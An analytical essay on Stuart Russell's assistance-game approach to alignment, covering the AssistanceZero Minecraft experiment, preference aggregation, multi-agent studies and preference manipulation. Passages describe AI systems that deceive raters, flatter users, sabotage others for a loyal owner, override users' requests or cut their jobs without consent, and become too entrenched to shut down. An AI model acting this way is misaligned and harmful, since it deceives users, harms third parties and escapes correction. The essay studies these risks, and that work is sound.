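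Alex Turner worries that Russell's design needs too many components to be right, and that worry is strongest here. In *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, he explains why the machine may fail to identify the person it serves. A machine has reason to improve its model of the world, because better predictions help with almost any goal, but it has no similar reason to correct a mistake about which part of that model is Harriet. If it counts the phone that completes her sentences as part of Harriet, it will learn the preferences of the two combined instead of hers alone.

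Turner's alternative, a machine that acts on predicted approval, seemed safer to him because it would not choose actions to maximize a signal over time. But a commenter noted that such a machine would have an incentive to hide any discovery its operator would rather not know about. Training language models on human ratings roughly resembles Turner's idea, although it does maximize a signal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out that raters sometimes approve of unhelpful answers that fool them, so this training can reward deception. They wanted to find out whether assistance games could replace this training.

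### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell and Anca Dragan, built their test in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. The person can see the plan of a house, but the assistant cannot. They gain a point for each block they place or break correctly and lose a point for each mistake. They cannot talk, so the assistant has to guess the plan from what the person builds. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

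The team first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant did not know the plan, so it got most blocks wrong at first, lost points, and learned to do almost nothing. After much tuning, it built 7% of the house. One adjustment was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. The team warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

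AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. A neural network uses the game so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The program uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves, then chooses moves that score well on average across the likely plans. With a simulated builder, it built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the builder had to place or break from 200 to 158.

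The team also had to decide how the simulated builder should behave, which tested the usual assumption about human choice. Two models built to maximize reward, one of them approximately Boltzmann-rational, finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Both models also predicted people's moves badly. The team chose a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded games by five people. It finished 26% in three minutes.

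They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on current commercial methods. One worked like autocomplete, making the moves it expected the person to make next. The other had the same initial training, then learned to imitate an expert human helper. Each worked with the improved simulated builder on 1,000 houses.

| Assistant | Blocks the builder placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
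|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2% |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Finally, 16 people each built a house once for practice and then four more times: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human. The order varied, and they did not know which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the imitation assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When AssistanceZero had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

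This is good evidence that the mathematics of assistance games can work on a sizable problem, which many researchers had doubted. It is weaker evidence of how the method compares with the way today's chatbots are trained. The imitation assistant learned from only nine games of expert play. The team also did not test full training on human ratings, because raters would have had to judge single moves, such as whether going left was better than going up.

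The experiment also avoids the difficulties of the third principle. The builders wanted exactly the house in the plan in front of them, so there were no regrets or conflicting wishes to interpret. During training, the program could check its guesses against the true plan of every house, but nobody has a similar record of people's true preferences about their lives. The game also didn't include an off switch.

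### What an assistant can guarantee

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), again including Russell, study the theory in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. A person and an assistant play an assistance game over many rounds, and the person's preference can change from one round to the next. The benchmark is the total they would have earned by using the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with knowledge of every round's preference.

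They give learning algorithms for both players that run in a reasonable time and guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of that benchmark, minus a shortfall. Over T rounds the total shortfall grows roughly as T to the power of 3/4, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. It falls about tenfold when the number of rounds rises 10,000-fold, or 100-fold if the players agree on a code beforehand. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which few computer scientists believe.

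The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The assistant sees the reward after every round, as if Robbie could read Harriet's satisfaction off a dial after each cup. The assistant therefore gets much of the information that it is supposed to infer under the third principle. The person also has to follow a prescribed algorithm, which real people will not do.

### Is there anything to learn?

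All of this work assumes that people have preferences for a machine to find, which Spizzirri (2026) doubts in *The Specification Trap*. A machine in an assistance game can be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks any two outcomes. But the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he was right, Spizzirri argues, the "true utility function" the machine is meant to estimate does not exist.

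Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, but that doesn't mean they are equally good. If they were, an extra $100 a year in one country would settle the matter, and it probably would not. Russell accepts that people don't know all their own preferences. He has never tried durian, which some people love and others find disgusting, so he doesn't know whether he would like it. One bite would tell him, but there may be no similar experience that would settle the choice between the two countries.

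Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target because people construct them from reasons and values, often while deciding. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly by interacting with the machine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that machines instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as what makes a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

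The best reply keeps Russell's proposal but drops the single scale. Robbie could hold several utility functions for Harriet, act when they all agree, and leave the choice to her when they conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss such representations. They also accept that one scale is good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price. Spizzirri objects that a machine cannot refer every conflict to a person. This matters little for emigration, which few people would want a machine to decide, but a good deal for content moderation online. A moderation system has to weigh free expression against safety too often to ask a person each time.

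A machine that followed role-based standards would still have to infer what people regard as good assistance from what they say and do, some of which is mistaken. One advantage of such standards is that people argue about them openly and write many of them down.

But giving up the single scale creates a problem for Russell. Suppose Robbie is about to file Harriet's emigration papers. The proof that it should ask her first relies on u, a single number for what the action is worth to her, and there may be no such number in this case. Robbie should obviously still ask, but Russell would need a different argument to show why.

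## Serving many people whose preferences change

So far Robbie has served only Harriet. But most of what a machine does for its owner also affects other people, and the owner's wishes change over the years, partly because of the machine. Russell devotes a chapter to these complications and leaves many of them unresolved.

Differences between people are easier for the machine to handle than conflicts between them, because it keeps a separate model of each person's preferences. It doesn't have to learn each model from scratch. For example, a robot that arrives in a Green Party household in Berkeley can immediately raise its estimate that the family recycles, and revise it if they turn out to drive monster trucks.

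### Loyal and utilitarian machines

A loyal machine serves only its owner's preferences. In Russell's example, Harriet discovers that her anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general. Her machine, Robbie, arranges a computer fault to delay the secretary-general's plane. Robbie would not consider this plan if Harriet cared about other people, but if she doesn't, its objective gives it no reason to avoid the plan.

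One remedy is to make Harriet pay for any harm Robbie does, as most US states do with the owners of dogs that bite. Russell replies that this gives Robbie a reason to avoid detection. Harms that break no law are even harder to prevent. A loyal Robbie jumps the queue at the supermarket, then walks past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream won't melt. People leave most legal loopholes alone because they understand the principles behind the law, or because they aren't clever enough to find them. Neither would restrain Robbie, and Russell imagines societies passing hundreds of new laws a day to close the loopholes machines find.

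A utilitarian machine gives equal weight to everyone's preferences. Suppose an action benefits Harriet by 1 and harms ten other people by 0.5 each. A loyal Robbie would act because it counts only Harriet's benefit, while a utilitarian Robbie would refuse because the total is 1 − 5 = −4.

Russell imagines Harriet coming home hungry to her utilitarian robot, Robbie, which tells her to make her own dinner because it is leaving to help people in Somalia, who need its help more. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and the people in Somalia would get no help. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. He suggests giving Robbie some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to the price she paid. Society might also compensate her for the time Robbie spends on others.

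If Robbie counts Harriet's preferences k times, the action above is worth k − 5, so Robbie goes ahead once k exceeds 5. Robin Hanson objected on Overcoming Bias that any extra weight on Harriet could lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her again. Suppose dinner is worth 1 to Harriet, and Robbie could do 100 units of good in Somalia in the same time. Robbie stays at home only if k is above 100. With that weight, it would also take an action that gave Harriet 1 and took 10 from each of ten other people.

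A single weight cannot solve both problems, but Robbie could weigh harm and help differently. A commenter on Hanson's review proposed a similar machine, which would treat gains and losses from the status quo asymmetrically. Suppose Robbie counts harm to strangers in full but counts help to them at one two-hundredth of its value. The trip to Somalia is then worth only 0.5, so Robbie makes dinner, and it still refuses to harm others by 5 so that Harriet can gain 1. Most people live roughly like this. But it is hard to decide what counts as harm. If Robbie buys the last loaf in the shop, it may have harmed the next customer or merely failed to help. Utilitarianism makes no basic distinction between the two, so Russell would have to add one.

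### Adding up preferences

The economist John Harsanyi gave a mathematical argument for adding preferences together. Suppose that each person's preferences obey the standard axioms of rational choice, so that a utility function can represent them, and that the machine's choices obey the same axioms. Suppose also that the machine must be indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. Harsanyi proved that the machine must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities, W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

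Under the condition, the machine cannot treat inequality as bad in itself. Suppose one coin toss gives both Alice and Bob a utility of 1 on heads and 0 on tails, while another gives 1 to Alice alone on heads and to Bob alone on tails. Each person's expected utility is 0.5 either way, so the machine must be indifferent between the tosses, even though the second always leaves one person worse off than the other. Russell still leaves room for inequality to matter, because people's own preferences can include a dislike of it.

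Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's preferences should get. A machine loyal only to Harriet satisfies it by giving her preferences all the weight. Harsanyi needed a separate argument to show that an impersonal decision-maker should weight everyone equally.

He also assumed that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the world. Russell and his colleagues found that when beliefs differ, each person's weight has to change over time in proportion to how well that person's beliefs predict what happens. For example, suppose Alice wants to go to the cinema and is 90% sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is 90% sure it will be sunny. Both like the plan of going to the cinema if it rains and the beach if it's sunny, because each expects to get their way. If it rains, Alice's weight relative to Bob's rises ninefold. Both accept this in advance,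 but badly informed people steadily lose influence over the machine as a result.

Adding people's utilities also requires a common scale. Alice may value a lollipop at +1 and a pinprick at −1, or at +1,000 and −1,000. Either way she would give up one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, so we cannot tell from her choices which scale is right. The economists William Stanley Jevons and Kenneth Arrow concluded that such comparisons between people are impossible or meaningless. The philosopher Robert Nozick added that even if they were possible, a "utility monster" with extremely intense pleasures could claim everyone else's resources.

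Russell is more hopeful. He suspects that people's scales differ, but not by very large factors, and that a machine could learn about them from facial expressions, brain activity, or how people trade things against a common measure such as time. But five minutes in an airport may not matter equally to everyone, so time has the same problem as lollipops. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* notes that welfare economics has no agreed solution, and develops Harsanyi's idea that people compare being one person in one situation with being a different person in a different situation.

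It matters how much people differ in the strength of their feelings. In the case of the ten strangers, even a utilitarian Robbie should act if Harriet really felt everything more than five times as strongly as they did. A selfish owner would therefore gain by convincing Robbie that she was unusually sensitive.

Russell also leaves open how to compare populations of different sizes. Adding up happiness can favour a vast population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller and much happier one. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and never found a way to avoid it that satisfied him. Russell thinks people need an answer before they ask machines for climate policies that affect how many people will exist.

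### Malice, envy and pride

People also have preferences about one another. In Russell's simplest model, Alice's utility is her own welfare plus a caring factor, C, times Bob's welfare. If C is negative, she enjoys his suffering. Harsanyi argued that such malice should be ignored because goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another, and Russell cautiously agrees.

Envy and pride are harder to dismiss because they are so common. Russell retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

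Let E measure how much Alice suffers when Bob is better off than she is, and P how much she enjoys being better off than Bob. Russell applies both to the difference in welfare, which gives:

Alice's utility = (1 + E + P) × her welfare + (C − E − P) × Bob's welfare

If C, E and P are all 0.2, Alice's utility is 1.4 times her own welfare minus 0.2 times Bob's. When Bob's welfare falls by 1, her utility rises by 0.2, even though she cares about him. His losses raise her utility whenever E and P together exceed C. A machine loyal to Alice would sacrifice up to a seventh of a unit of her welfare to take one unit from Bob.

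How Alice's envy and pride affect a utilitarian machine depends on Bob. If he is just as caring, envious and proud as she is, the total of their utilities is 1.2 times her welfare plus 1.2 times his. Their envy and pride cancel out, and the machine weighs their welfare equally. But if Bob cares about Alice as much as she cares about him and feels no envy or pride, the total is 1.6 times her welfare plus 0.8 times his. The machine then gives Alice's welfare twice the weight of Bob's because she is envious and proud. Counting envy and pride therefore rewards the people who feel them, which is a good reason to ignore these feelings.

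To ignore envy and pride, the machine first has to identify them. An Alice who does not care about Bob, and whose E and P add up to one sixth, would make the same trade-offs between her welfare and his as the Alice above. Without envy and pride, the Alice above would still care about Bob, while this one would be indifferent to him. Russell makes this point without the arithmetic, and adds that pride may be essential to self-esteem. Many goods, such as an Olympic medal, are valuable partly because other people don't have them.

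A machine could avoid the problem by never counting a loss to Bob as a benefit to Alice, whatever the source of her feelings. It would give her own welfare its normal weight and treat any negative weight she places on Bob's as zero. This would sometimes overlook real affection, but the machine would not have to work out which of Alice's feelings are respectable.

### Would everyone's machines keep one another honest?

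Hanson thinks Russell fears loyal machines because he imagines that only Harriet has one. If nearly everyone had one, he argues, the other robots would watch for theft and queue-jumping and coordinate to discourage them, and cheating would be no worse than with clever human servants. Rohin Shah similarly but more tentatively suggested that the way people already penalize those who break social norms might scale up naturally, depending on whether AI helps more with breaking norms or with detecting and punishing violations.

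In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of AI agents, each serving one user, with a single agent that served everybody. The agents in a team had to share resources and could message one another. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers tried to get their code merged before a deadline, and patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

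| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, groups made a shared food order or booking, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent met the request about twice as often as a team did.

Some agents behaved much as Russell feared. Those running on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen, a Chinese model, stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. In the shared bookings, even with other people's agents present, at least one agent overrode the user's request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model.

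But many of the failures had little to do with cheating. In larger teams, fewer agents did anything, and agents often completed an order before reading their messages. Simple rules helped a lot. Clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic team to 95%, higher than the single agent's result. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% of ordinary reruns.

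The study did not test whether agents catch cheats or compare them with human servants, so it does not refute Hanson. It does suggest that order among machines depends on someone designing the rules. The single agent's success also supports Russell's utilitarian machine, at least where a group can share one and no individual has to buy a robot that would leave to help needier people in Somalia.

Harm can also come from the way many systems interact, even when no machine breaks a rule, and policing would not help with that. In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Russell accepted that Russell's model of one human and one machine "is not enough" for this reason. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies together wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Nobody in particular was responsible, and people could reverse the damage afterwards.

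Critch and Russell also tell a fictional story in which companies automate their management, then their workforce. The most automated companies are the fastest, so they prefer to trade with one another. Eventually, they can together mine, build and transport everything they need without people. By the time they start to use up farmland and drinking water, everyone depends on them too much to shut them down. Hanson's watchful robots would have no violation to report, since each company is only trying to compete. Critch and Russell conclude that regulators will eventually need to monitor how computing systems interact worldwide.

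### Which self should the machine serve?

Even a machine that serves only one person has to decide which of her preferences to follow as they change. In the Greek legend, Ulysses tells his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release when he hears the Sirens. His earlier self was obviously right. Patients often change their minds about end-of-life care once they become seriously ill, and it is much less obvious that the preferences they had when healthy should overrule the ones they have now.

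Under Russell's principles, machines serve the preferences that living people currently hold. This keeps the values of 2019 from binding people in 2099, who might object to them as we would object to living by Roman views on slavery. Russell also distinguishes updating a preference, by learning more about what one likes, from changing it, as a drug or brain surgery might. A machine could not follow a rule against ever changing people's preferences, because any useful robot alters its owner's experiences, and experience alters preferences.

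Wright (2023) worries in *Humanity Compatible* that a machine built to satisfy preferences would manipulate people for their own good. For example, if someone refuses a painful treatment out of fear, although she knows she needs it, the machine might conclude that she really wants the treatment and pressure her into it. Wright would rather the machine first respect her decision and then help her with her fear. Russell can partly answer this, because preferences in his sense cover how things happen as well as how they turn out. If Harriet wants to climb Everest, she does not want the robot Robbie to carry her to the top. But a person's preference against being manipulated no longer protects her if the machine can change that preference.

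Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, examine this danger mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They take a standard model of decision-making and let the person's reward function change, partly in response to what the machine does. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them, so the first one scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him the theories breaks even after two steps and is 100 ahead after three. Over any period longer than two steps, a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him.

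They compare eight definitions of what the machine should maximize and find a serious weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The machine gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The machine locks in old preferences |
| The person as they would have become without the machine | The machine can't help them do better than that |
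| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The machine can often do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | The machine serves clickbait |
| One version of the person chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version the person could become, none worse off than if the machine did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Russell's phrase "current preferences" could mean the preferences a person has today or those he will have at each later moment. If the machine plans using the later preferences, it has a reason to change them. If it plans using only today's preferences, it has no such reason, but it would also leave a conspiracy theorist as he is.

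Training chatbots on human ratings resembles the case in the second row, because people rate an answer when it may already have persuaded them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may explain why models flatter users or hide information from them.

Russell proposes that machines learn people's preferences about how their preferences change. Harriet may be happy to let travel, debate or quiet reflection change her mind, without knowing in which direction, but not to let a machine do it by stealth. Carroll and colleagues found that a different story with the same numbers could make the influence look desirable. A tutor who gives a reluctant pupil a love of mathematics might fit the numbers in Bob's case. The tutor differs from the conspiracy feed largely in how the change came about, which Russell's proposal takes into account and the eight definitions leave out.

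It does not remove the problem, because a machine could also influence which methods of persuasion people find acceptable. One partial safeguard would be to judge each method by what people thought of it before the machine used it on them. That would lock in some old views about persuasion, but that seems less harmful than locking in everything a person wants.

### Do social media algorithms change people?

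Russell believes that machines already alter people's preferences to make those preferences easier to satisfy. He argues in the book that social media algorithms maximize clicks by making users more predictable, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. He lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO among the consequences.

An algorithm that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to change users' preferences. Suppose a moderate user clicks on 10 of every 100 items and would click on 13 if he became more extreme, but the algorithm loses 60 clicks while changing him. The extra clicks make up for that loss after another 2,000 items. An algorithm that considers only the next click would never deliberately accept the loss, though it could still push him in the same direction by accident. Planning further ahead can also help users. According to Carroll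 and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait, which gets clicks now but makes people trust the recommendations less.

An incentive does not show that any algorithm has radicalized people. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) cited one study that found social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and others that found YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalize viewers and might even do the opposite. But some of this evidence was correlational, and the YouTube studies left out earlier versions of the algorithm, which some people thought were much worse.

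Click records alone can't show whether an algorithm made people more extreme, because extremists who seek out extreme material leave much the same trail as moderates whom an algorithm has converted. Russell later softened his claim. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he still wrote that the algorithms learn to manipulate people, but said only that this "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism. The cautious version is easier to defend, since an algorithm's incentive to change people doesn't prove that it revived fascism.
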